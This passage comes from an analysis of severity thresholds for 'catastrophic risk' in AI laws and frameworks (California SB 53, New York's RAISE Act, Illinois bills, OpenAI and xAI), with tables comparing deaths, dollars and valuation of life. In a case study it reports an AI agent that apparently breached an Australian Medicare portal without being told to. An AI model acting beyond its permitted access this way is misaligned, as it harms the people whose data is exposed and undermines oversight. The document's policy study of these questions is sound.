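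The remaining kind is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means harm that exceeds one of the two figures, but it could also cover smaller harm from a risk that was foreseeably catastrophic. Suppose someone with a model's expert help releases a pathogen that could easily have killed thousands, and a quick response limits the deaths to eight. A cautious developer would report the attack because part of a catastrophic risk came about, but another could argue that the harm was too small to count.

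SB 53's reporting duty was considerably wider in July 2025, when developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone, and any loss of control that damaged rights in money or property. The committee's September analysis lists the change among several that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. As a result, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. This is strange for an early-warning system, because stolen weights are one of the clearest warnings.

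New York and Illinois use the same four kinds of incident but allow only 72 hours to report them. In New York, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The trade groups seeking changes to SB 53 had complained that its 15-day limit was inflexible, since a company may not have all the facts by then.

### How the figures moved

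SB 1047 set a financial threshold of $500 million but gave no number of deaths, referring only to "mass casualties", which it left undefined. It also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of "comparable severity", a catch-all that SB 53 lacks. In his veto message, as the Assembly committee quotes it, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they operated in high-risk settings, but he didn't dispute how much harm it treated as critical.

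State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year. Its July text set thresholds of more than 100 people and more than $1 billion. By the version of 5 September, the number of people had fallen to more than 50. The committee's September analysis doesn't explain this change or the doubling of SB 1047's financial figure. It lists the concessions to the bill's opponents at length, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. Halving the number of people isn't on that list, and it brings more risks within the law. It may have been an easy way to give the bill's supporters something while other changes narrowed the bill, but that's a guess.

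The dispute does not seem to have been about the figures. In the letter the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test, the whistleblower rules, the handling of trade secrets and the fines. Anthropic's letter of support loosely described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Neither letter argues for a specific number, such as 50 or 100.

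New York reached the same figure by another route. In the New York State Senate's text, the RAISE Act as first passed set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. She signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

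Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes New York's law as weakened, with good reason, even though the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 and so covers more risks. The threshold fell because the governor wanted California's text, which used the lower figure. The rewritten version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* consists mainly of duties to publish and report, and it no longer bans deploying unreasonably risky models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the maximum fines are a tenth of what they were, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

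This sequence has also made some published comparisons outdated. A table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists New York's threshold as 100 deaths, which was correct for the bill the governor had just signed but not for the law that will take effect.

Illinois then adopted California's definition in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act adds annual independent audits, which California had dropped. Both the audits and the duty to publish a framework start in 2028. Capitol News Illinois reports that the bill was signed on 6 July 2026, and that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market and so in effect create a national standard. If they're right, a number that California chose within a few weeks, without recording why,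 now applies to much of the industry.

California has no regular process for revisiting the threshold in its definition of "catastrophic risk". Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" each year, but not to this one. The responsible agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws in their annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

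| Law or bill | People | Money | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | No release at unreasonable risk; fines tied to training cost |
| California SB 53, July 2025 text | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published protocol and incident reports |
| California SB 53 as enacted (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published framework and incident reports; fines up to $1 million |
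| New York RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No deployment at unreasonable risk; fines up to $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published framework and incident reports; fines up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | As in New York, with annual audits |
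| Illinois SB 3444 (2026 bill) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion in property damage | Protection from liability |
| Future of Life Institute model bill (2026) | 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries | $1 billion in property damage | Strict liability |

### Thresholds that decide who pays

The severity thresholds in the last two rows of the table serve a different purpose. They apply after a disaster and determine whether victims can recover their losses from the developer.

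Illinois SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability when their models cause death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer would need a public safety plan and must not have caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI publicly backed it in April, according to PPC Land. Anthropic opposed it, and a company spokesman called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would create a reporting system for incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

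Lowering the threshold has opposite effects in the two bills, so the figures of 100 and 50 don't show that OpenAI wants a higher bar than Anthropic. A lower threshold would give developers more to report under SB 3261, but it would give them more protection under SB 3444, because that bill's liability shield covers harms that reach the threshold. Under SB 3444, a developer whose model killed 99 people would face ordinary lawsuits, while one whose model killed 100 could be shielded from them.

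OpenAI argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Two law professors whom Munis interviewed disagreed. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law doesn't normally consider the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring victims to show intent or recklessness sets a very low bar for companies. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a weak duty to publish a plan. Their objection is hard to answer, because the protection would take effect at the scale of disaster where companies most need an incentive to take care.

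The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written model legislation for lawmakers. Under *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from its AI model, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, activities for which courts already impose strict liability. It also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company.

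The institute counts harm as catastrophic at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a "significant disruption of critical infrastructure". Deaths and injuries have separate thresholds, so an attack that killed 90 people and seriously injured 400 wouldn't qualify on casualties, although it would reach nearly ten times California's threshold. The institute's definition is otherwise broader. It isn't limited to listed kinds of conduct, so the power-grid accident could count. Harm can also accumulate over any 12-month period, so the 50 bank thefts would count if stolen money is property damage. Developers would find "significant disruption" the hardest criterion to apply because it has no numerical threshold.

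### The EU code and the White House accord

European rules for general-purpose AI set numerical thresholds for the model, but no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators may also consider the model's reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

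The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the kind of harm, and a single death is enough to trigger one. Each developer defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable, so a company that needs a severity figure for its European framework has to choose or borrow one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses California's figure for both jurisdictions.

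In the United States, President Trump and the large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The commitments with deadlines so far concern how companies organise their safety work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors need to know which harms the controls should prevent, so those standards could lead to a federal severity threshold. They could just as easily leave each company to set its own, as happened after the Seoul summit.

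### Two cases from 2026

Two incidents from 2026 show how the parts of SB 53's definition work together. The discussion below uses them to test the wording and doesn't determine anyone's legal duties, which would depend on facts that investigators and courts would have to establish.

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). A November report by Futurism on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the thieves' other steps didn't need AI.

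The amount is more than six times SB 53's threshold, and cryptocurrency is intangible property. Although the preparation took months, the loss looks like one theft, which would make it a single incident. SB 53 also requires that a frontier model was involved, so it wouldn't apply to a loss of any size if Binance had built its tool on a small model.

Segal's argument bears on whether AI made a material contribution, but doesn't settle it. Suppose a theft involves ten steps that need no AI and one that depends on it. If the thieves couldn't have reached the money without that one step, the AI's contribution was surely material. If they had other ways to get it and the tool only saved them time, the contribution may not have been material.

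The list of conduct is the hardest part of the definition for the theft to meet. People planned and directed it, so it's hard to say that a model acted with no meaningful human oversight. The statute doesn't say whose oversight it means, so someone could argue that only the rightful user's counts, and that Binance wasn't supervising its tool while thieves controlled it. The tool also escaped its user's control in a sense, but "evading" suggests that the model got away by itself, and this one was following someone else's instructions. The theft, which is the largest loss in this comparison, therefore probably falls outside the definition. It would have been much more likely to qualify under the July 2025 text, because a tool that "assists" in a cyberattack was enough.

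The other case is nearly the opposite. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

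The agent's conduct fits SB 53's definition well. If nobody told the agent to enter the portal, it carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, evaded its user's control, or both. Causation is also clear, because the agent itself entered the portal. But the breach's minor effects were far below 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it wasn't a catastrophe under SB 53. It is still evidence about a catastrophic risk, since an agent that enters one government system uninvited might enter a more dangerous one, and a developer's framework should account for that.

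The breach probably wasn't a reportable incident either. It didn't involve stolen model weights, and its direct effects were minor, which suggests that nobody was hurt. The remaining category, deception, would apply only if the agent had misled OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Earlier definitions would have treated the breach differently. SB 1047's safety incidents included a model acting in ways a user had not requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Willkie (2025) describes a similar rule in the first version of the RAISE Act, which covered any incident that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk. If the breach had met that version's test, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it. But the report would have gone to officials in New York, and the Australians might still have been waiting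 in September.

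## Choosing how many deaths or dollars count as severe

The Medicare breach fell far short of California's threshold, yet most regulators would want to hear about an event like it, which is a good reason to set a severity threshold low. OpenAI also had a good reason for setting its own threshold high.

### The case for a high bar

OpenAI explains in its footnote defining severe harm that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes safety frameworks as a layer of scrutiny on top of a company's ordinary risk management. The Forum's example of large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

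The argument is strongest if a few events cause nearly all the damage, as past disasters suggest they do. The table of six events below includes the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic accounts for more than 99.9% of the deaths and about 99% of the financial losses in the table, so preventing it alone would have prevented almost all the harm. Six hand-picked events can't prove a general rule, but the few largest wars and epidemics have also caused most of the deaths from such events.

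A low threshold also creates far more work. Smaller harms take less ability to cause, so the framework covers weaker models. A threshold of $1 billion also begins to cover fairly ordinary crime, such as ransomware attacks, in which gangs lock an organisation's files and demand payment. To prevent these attacks, a developer would have to restrict its model's help with finding software flaws, and many people who ask for that help are trying to fix them. A developer that spreads its safety staff across every billion-dollar crime also has less time for risks from pathogens, and few people can run the careful laboratory studies with novices that help assess those risks.

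Losses of $1 billion are also fairly common. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites official counts of 14 natural disasters in 2018 and 27 in 2024 that each cost the United States more than $1 billion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have written that a harm isn't severe if it happens regularly, such as the crash of a self-driving car. By that test a $1 billion loss might not be severe either. Someone who wanted a low threshold could answer that AI systems don't routinely destroy $1 billion of property, even though hurricanes do. The test doesn't settle whether to count losses from all causes or only those caused by AI.

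The weak point in the case for a high threshold is the assumption that someone can predict which attacks will be enormous. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. The sarin was impure and the method was crude, and 14 people died. Purer sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed hundreds on the same trains. A capability test can show whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but the result would be much the same whether the attack killed 14 people or 1,400. A company that excludes smaller attacks from its framework may well exclude larger ones without meaning to.

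### The case for a low bar

No known AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people, so a company that studies only events of that size has no cases to learn from. There are plenty of smaller cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam carried out with AI's help and attackers who used AI to plan bombings. Both fall far below thresholds of $1 billion or 50 deaths, but a developer can learn from them how people get around its safeguards.

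Other fields set very low thresholds for reporting. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) describes several. Under DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in finance, one of the tests for a "major" incident is a cost above €100,000. Governments must tell the World Health Organization about even a single case of smallpox, whatever its consequences.

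A low threshold can also give earlier warning, as its supporters argue, when harm grows in steps, as cybercrime can. If criminals use a model to steal $20 million, then $200 million, a developer with a low threshold has time to act before they steal $2 billion. It gives no such warning of a contagious pathogen, because the first release could be the worst. Gomez and colleagues object to any rule that waits for confirmed harm, because the developer who sees the danger usually can't see the victims. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 deaths to 50 does little to fix this, because the rule still applies only after people have died. Gomez and colleagues would alert other countries immediately, without a casualty count, if a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, if somebody stole the weights of a dangerous model, or if a developer lost control of its system.

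A low threshold brings in more reports of minor incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that too broad a definition could overwhelm the people who have to respond. They also point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see an incident at an early stage, and have the least incentive to report it. That supports making low-level reporting compulsory, since a voluntary system would miss many of the cases where reports are most needed.

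Much of the disagreement goes away if reporting and release have separate figures. Reporting a false alarm takes some staff time, but withholding a useful model over one does a great deal of harm to its users and developer. A company can therefore learn from a $25 million scam without delaying a launch over every possible scam of that size. For release, which is the harder decision, the Tokyo attack is a reason to keep the death figure fairly low, because small and large attacks with the same weapon need such similar help. The case for a low money figure is weaker, given how often $1 billion losses happen. A developer can raise or lower one figure without changing the other.

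### Borrowing a figure from another field

Most people who need a number look for one already in use. Two popular choices are the UK government's National Risk Register, a public list of the main dangers facing the country, and the scale of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical security. Other sources include the US military's equipment safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), and the range for global catastrophes that Bostrom and Ćirković gave in their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

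| Scale | Level | Deaths | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Critical (second highest of four) | None | $1 million to $10 million |
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic (highest of four) | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
| UK National Risk Register | Moderate (third of five) | Up to 200 | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic (highest of five) | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
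| NPSA | Severe | 101 to 1,000 | Billions of pounds |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Too small for a global catastrophe | 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Large enough for a global catastrophe | 10 million | $10 trillion |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the register's figures for a moderate event, in this case a cyberattack on a water company. The register's "significant" level, between moderate and catastrophic, covers 200 to 1,000 deaths.

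One death is enough for a catastrophe under the American standard, MIL-STD-882E, while Bostrom and Ćirković's range could require millions. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's law but, judged on deaths alone, no more than moderate on the British register. These scales differ because they serve different purposes. Engineers use MIL-STD-882E to design a single aircraft or vehicle, where a fault that could kill one crew member is about the worst kind. Bostrom and Ćirković were defining a subject for research.

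The British register helps the government prepare the UK's emergency services. Its assessors look mainly at harm within the UK, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. A thousand deaths is about one in 69,000 people in the UK, and the same share of the world's population would be nearly 120,000 people. A developer with users in every country could defend either number as a threshold, depending on whether it compares the deaths with the population of the country hit or of the whole world.

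The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also took their figures from existing sources. They found no definition of severe harm, so they looked at New York's RAISE Act and the NPSA scale, whose "severe" level also covers a single incident with thousands of casualties. They set the threshold for severe harm at more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers therefore use the British casualty figures, which are much higher than New York's. An attack that killed 60 people and seriously injured 300 would be catastrophic by New York's figures but not even severe by the reviewers'. Their appendix sets the threshold at "greater than 100 fatalities", but the main text mistakenly gives a range of 100 to 1,000, which read literally would exclude an attack that killed 5,000. An upper limit makes sense on the NPSA's scale because worse events belong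 to a higher level, but a single level borrowed as a threshold should not have one.

The reviewers had about four person-months for the whole job and needed a clear definition to test an argument, so it was reasonable for them to borrow a figure. A company that will withhold models based on its figure needs a better reason for choosing it than that a government office uses it for something else.

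### Asking what a society could not absorb

A developer could instead start from the point at which a community can no longer cope. The definition of a catastrophic incident in the US Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* partly takes this approach. It has no casualty figure and includes incidents that may rapidly exceed the resources of state, local and private authorities in the area.

This approach gives a reason to draw a line somewhere. While hospitals have room, twice as many patients means roughly twice as much harm. Once they are full, people start to die of injuries that doctors could have treated, and the harm grows faster than the number of patients.

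A threshold based on hospital capacity would vary from place to place. Two hundred people with nerve-agent poisoning would overwhelm a rural county's hospitals, but hospitals in and around Tokyo saw more than 5,000 patients after the sarin attack. A developer doesn't know where an attack will happen, so it would have to choose a typical city, estimate how many patients its hospitals could treat, and use that estimate as the threshold. The threshold would then be a fixed number of casualties again, but the developer could explain how it chose that number.

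### Six past disasters and three bars

Another way to choose a threshold is to list events that a sensible definition should include, then check which thresholds include them. The table below applies three thresholds to six events. The lowest is California's, leaving out injuries. The middle one is close to the reviewers' threshold and to xAI's earlier figure. The highest uses the lowest values that fit OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions".

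Death tolls for the 2001 anthrax letters and the 2017 NotPetya attack are fairly well established, but the financial estimates vary with what people include. The FBI counts five dead and 17 ill from the anthrax letters. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) estimated that decontaminating the buildings cost about $320 million, while the FBI put the total damage above $1 billion. A White House assessment, which a former official confirmed to *Wired*, put the damage from NotPetya, malware released by Russian military hackers, at more than $10 billion.

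The reviewers' figure for the CrowdStrike outage covers only the UK. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that the 11 September attacks cost the city $33 billion to $36 billion, while the city's comptroller estimated $83 billion to $95 billion. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the pandemic would cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024.

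| Event | Deaths | Losses | 50 deaths or $1 billion | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 14 | No standard estimate | No | No | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | $320 million to over $1 billion | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None known | Over $10 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | None confirmed | At least $2 billion in the UK; $5.4 billion for large US companies | Yes | Yes | No |
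| 11 September 2001 | 2,977, without the hijackers | $33 billion to $95 billion for New York City | Yes | Yes | Yes, on deaths |
| COVID-19 | 14.9 million in 2020 and 2021 | $13.8 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Thresholds of 50 and 100 deaths differ only for events that kill between 50 and 100 people, such as the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52, and the attacks in Norway in 2011, which killed 77. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a framework should cover the deadliest attacks by individuals and small groups using ordinary weapons. Someone might reasonably think it should, but legislators and companies have changed the figure several times without discussing that question.

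Both of the lower thresholds exclude the Tokyo attack and may exclude the anthrax letters. These are among the best-known chemical and biological attacks of recent decades, and the kind that almost every framework is supposed to prevent. Counting injuries makes more difference here than halving the required number of deaths. Hospitals classed 17 of the Tokyo patients as critical and 37 as severe, so the attack narrowly meets California's actual threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It easily meets the reviewers' definition, because thousands of people needed treatment.

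The sarin and anthrax attacks and both computer-related events fall below the highest bar. NotPetya is often called the most expensive cyberattack in history, and it did about a tenth of the damage that this bar requires. OpenAI could fairly reply that it designed its framework for harms that haven't happened yet, but then no past cyberattack can help it judge what a model would have to do to reach the bar. The 11 September attacks meet it only because of the deaths, since the highest estimate of the cost to the city is a little under $100 billion.

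The CrowdStrike outage is the least obvious candidate for a severe harm, since it was an accident with no known deaths. But the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a new entry for "digital resilience failure" that draws on the outage. A $1 billion threshold includes events like this one, so a developer that wants to cover only weapons and sabotage would have to exclude them explicitly.

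The table classifies past events by the harm they caused, but a developer has to consider how much harm an event could cause. British officials assess each risk in the register by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding very unlikely extremes. By that standard, the sarin attack would probably exceed 100 deaths and might exceed 1,000, and the anthrax letters would also look much worse. A developer that raised its threshold from 50 to 100 deaths but switched from likely tolls to reasonable worst cases would probably cover more risks than before. Few frameworks specify which of the two they use.

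### The cliff at the bar

A developer that uses any single figure will treat nearly identical cases very differently. Suppose its threshold is 100 deaths, and its experts expect one kind of attack to kill 90 people and another to kill 110. The developer must have strong safeguards against the second before release, but can leave the first to its ordinary usage rules. Nobody can estimate the toll of a hypothetical attack that precisely. A realistic range for either might be 10 to 1,000 deaths, so the difference between 90 and 110 is mostly chance. The threshold also gives staff who want to launch the model a reason to argue for an estimate below 100.

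OpenAI's "thousands" has no exact lower limit. The table above starts it at 1,000, but the word is plural, so another reader could start at 2,000, and few people who expected 1,300 deaths would say "thousands". If an attack were likely to kill 1,500 people, OpenAI would have to decide what the word means, probably when a finished model was ready for release. The vague figure would make it easier to decide in the company's favour, and outsiders couldn't show that it had broken its rule. If OpenAI wrote "at least 1,000" instead, it would lose only flexibility that it shouldn't want.

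A vague threshold does less harm when no decision depends on it. Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately left open whether a disaster that kills between 10,000 and 10 million people is severe enough to count, because they didn't think their field needed a precise cut-off yet.

### Ladders of severity

A developer or regulator can replace a single threshold with several levels, each with its own response. Gomez and colleagues use a five-level scale from MIT in their proposal for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The levels are negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic, and assessors apply them separately to ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy.

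The MIT research group FutureTech has published figures for a closely related severity scale. Substantial harm means 1 to 99 deaths or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm means 100 to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, or a loss of at least $100 billion.

The MIT scale's severe level covers both an attack that kills 150 people and one that kills 900,000, which is too wide a range for deciding how strong a safeguard should be. The British register's steps are much smaller, and its top level starts at only five times the upper limit for moderate harm. The MIT scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The losses from NotPetya fall in that gap, as do most estimates of the losses from 11 September.

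Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident to other countries if any one kind of harm reached the severe level, which starts at 100 deaths or $100 million. A small difference in harm near that threshold can therefore change the result of the severity test. The scale has five levels, but only the boundary between substantial and severe affects the test. Using several levels avoids an abrupt change only if each level leads to a different response, such as a report at one level, an outside review at the next and a delayed release at the one above.

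Other parts of the proposal do more to reduce the effect of a strict cutoff. An incident below the severity threshold can still be reported to other governments if it is spreading across borders or has done permanent damage that affects other countries. A near miss leads to an "alert", which shares information without calling for a joint response.

The researchers tried their scheme on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let one program use another. By MIT FutureTech's figures, a privacy breach of that size would count as substantial, one level too low for escalation. It would not have met California's threshold either.

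Ladders are also useful for forecasting harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks by probability and severity. As MIT FutureTech describes the exercise, experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each amount of harm was over the next five years. An expert who puts 5 points on catastrophic and 60 on minor tells a developer much more than one who says only whether a risk passes 1,000 deaths.

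But more levels mean more chances to choose the wrong one. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used a language model to rate incidents on a five-level scale. In spot checks, about 20% of its ratings differed from a human's by one or two levels. Differences were more common for harms that depend on judgement, such as discrimination, than for harms that assessors can count. Mylius also doesn't treat a level as equally bad for every kind of harm, so a severe loss of privacy need not be as bad as a severe loss of life, but the rule that Gomez and colleagues propose gives both the same response.

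## Putting deaths, injuries and money on one scale

A threshold in the form "N deaths or $X" treats the two harms as equally severe, so dividing the money by the deaths gives an exchange rate between them. Leaving injuries aside for now, SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion give $20 million per death. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses 100 deaths and $1 billion, which gives $10 million per death. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The lowest readings of those terms, 1,000 deaths and $100 billion, give $100 million per death.

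OpenAI's rate is the least certain because both of its figures are vague. If "thousands" meant 5,000 and the $100 billion stayed the same, the rate would be $20 million, the same as California's.

### How the US government values small risks of death

Governments need an exchange rate between deaths and money to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They call this rate the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to each expected death avoided. The current US figure for transport is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department updates each year.

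In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a death at the victim's expected earnings. Many people thought this too low, since families don't value their relatives mainly for their pay. Economists now look at what people give up for a little more safety, and the department relies on studies of wages. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, together they earn an extra $10 million a year, and about one of them dies from the added risk. Their value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million. This figure is the total of the small sums they each accepted for a small risk, not an amount for which any of them agreed to die.

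Real jobs also differ in skill, industry and other things that influence pay, so researchers have to isolate the effect of danger. They must also assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists 15 wage studies that used a national census of fatal workplace injuries. The department set six aside, two of them because their results were implausibly high. The other nine gave values from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, averaging $9.14 million.

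The department then updates the figure for changes in prices and incomes:

VSL now = VSL then × (prices now ÷ prices then) × (real incomes now ÷ real incomes then)^ε

The exponent ε is the percentage by which the value rises when real incomes rise by 1%. Estimates range from about 0.5 to well above 1, and the department chose 1. Between 2012 and 2015 prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%, so the value rose from $9.14 million to $9.6 million.

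Because the studies disagree, the department also asks its analysts to try a low and a high value. When the main figure was $9.6 million, these were $5.4 million and $13.4 million. The same proportions today would give a range of about $8 million to $20 million. xAI's rate falls inside that range, California's is at the top of it, and OpenAI's is about five times the upper limit.

The method only works for small risks. At $14.2 million per life, a person would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which is believable. At the same rate, they would pay $1.42 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, which is more than most people have. An attack that kills 50 people in a large country is a small risk to any one resident beforehand, so the official value is reasonable to use for thresholds like California's. It is of very little use for a pandemic that might kill a tenth of the population.

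### Why a mismatch can matter

A legislator could reply that 50 deaths and $1 billion are two separate signs that something has gone very wrong, and that using both as thresholds doesn't imply they are equally bad. In the same way, a house can have a smoke alarm and a burglar alarm without anyone asking whether the smallest fire that sets off one is exactly as bad as the smallest burglary that sets off the other.

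When legislators halved the number of people in SB 53's threshold and left the dollar amount unchanged, they doubled the implied rate from $10 million to $20 million per person. It's very unlikely that they had decided a life was worth twice as much as before. The figures aren't evidence of how legislators value a life, and it would be unfair to quote them that way.

But the ratio still has unintended effects. Biological attacks mostly kill people, while cyberattacks mostly cost money. If the money figure is high compared with the death figure, a cyberattack has to do far more harm than a biological one before it counts as severe. The table converts each threshold's deaths to dollars, at the official $14.2 million per death, to compare them with its money figure. It also includes some of the scales from other fields.

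| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied money per death | The deaths at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (lowest readings) | 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million | $14.2 billion |
| California SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | $710 million |
| xAI, August 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.42 billion |
| MIL-STD-882E, catastrophic | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $14.2 million |
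| Bostrom and Ćirković, lower end | 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million | $142 billion |
| MIT FutureTech, severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million | $1.42 billion |
| MIT FutureTech, catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | $14.2 trillion |

California's two figures are fairly close on this measure, and so are xAI's. OpenAI's threshold is much higher for money than for deaths. A biological attack that killed 1,000 people would count as severe, but a cyberattack that cost $90 billion would not, although the cyberattack's harm is more than six times as large at the official rate. MIT FutureTech's scale instead has a much higher threshold for deaths. It rates a $100 billion cyberattack as catastrophic, but an epidemic has to kill a million people to get the same rating.

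Koessler and colleagues say that one of the main reasons to state limits in common units is consistency between risks. If a company measures hacking and biological risks in the same units, it can hold both to the same level and divide its safety work accordingly. They add that a company could get the same benefit by estimating its risks in common units without setting a limit.

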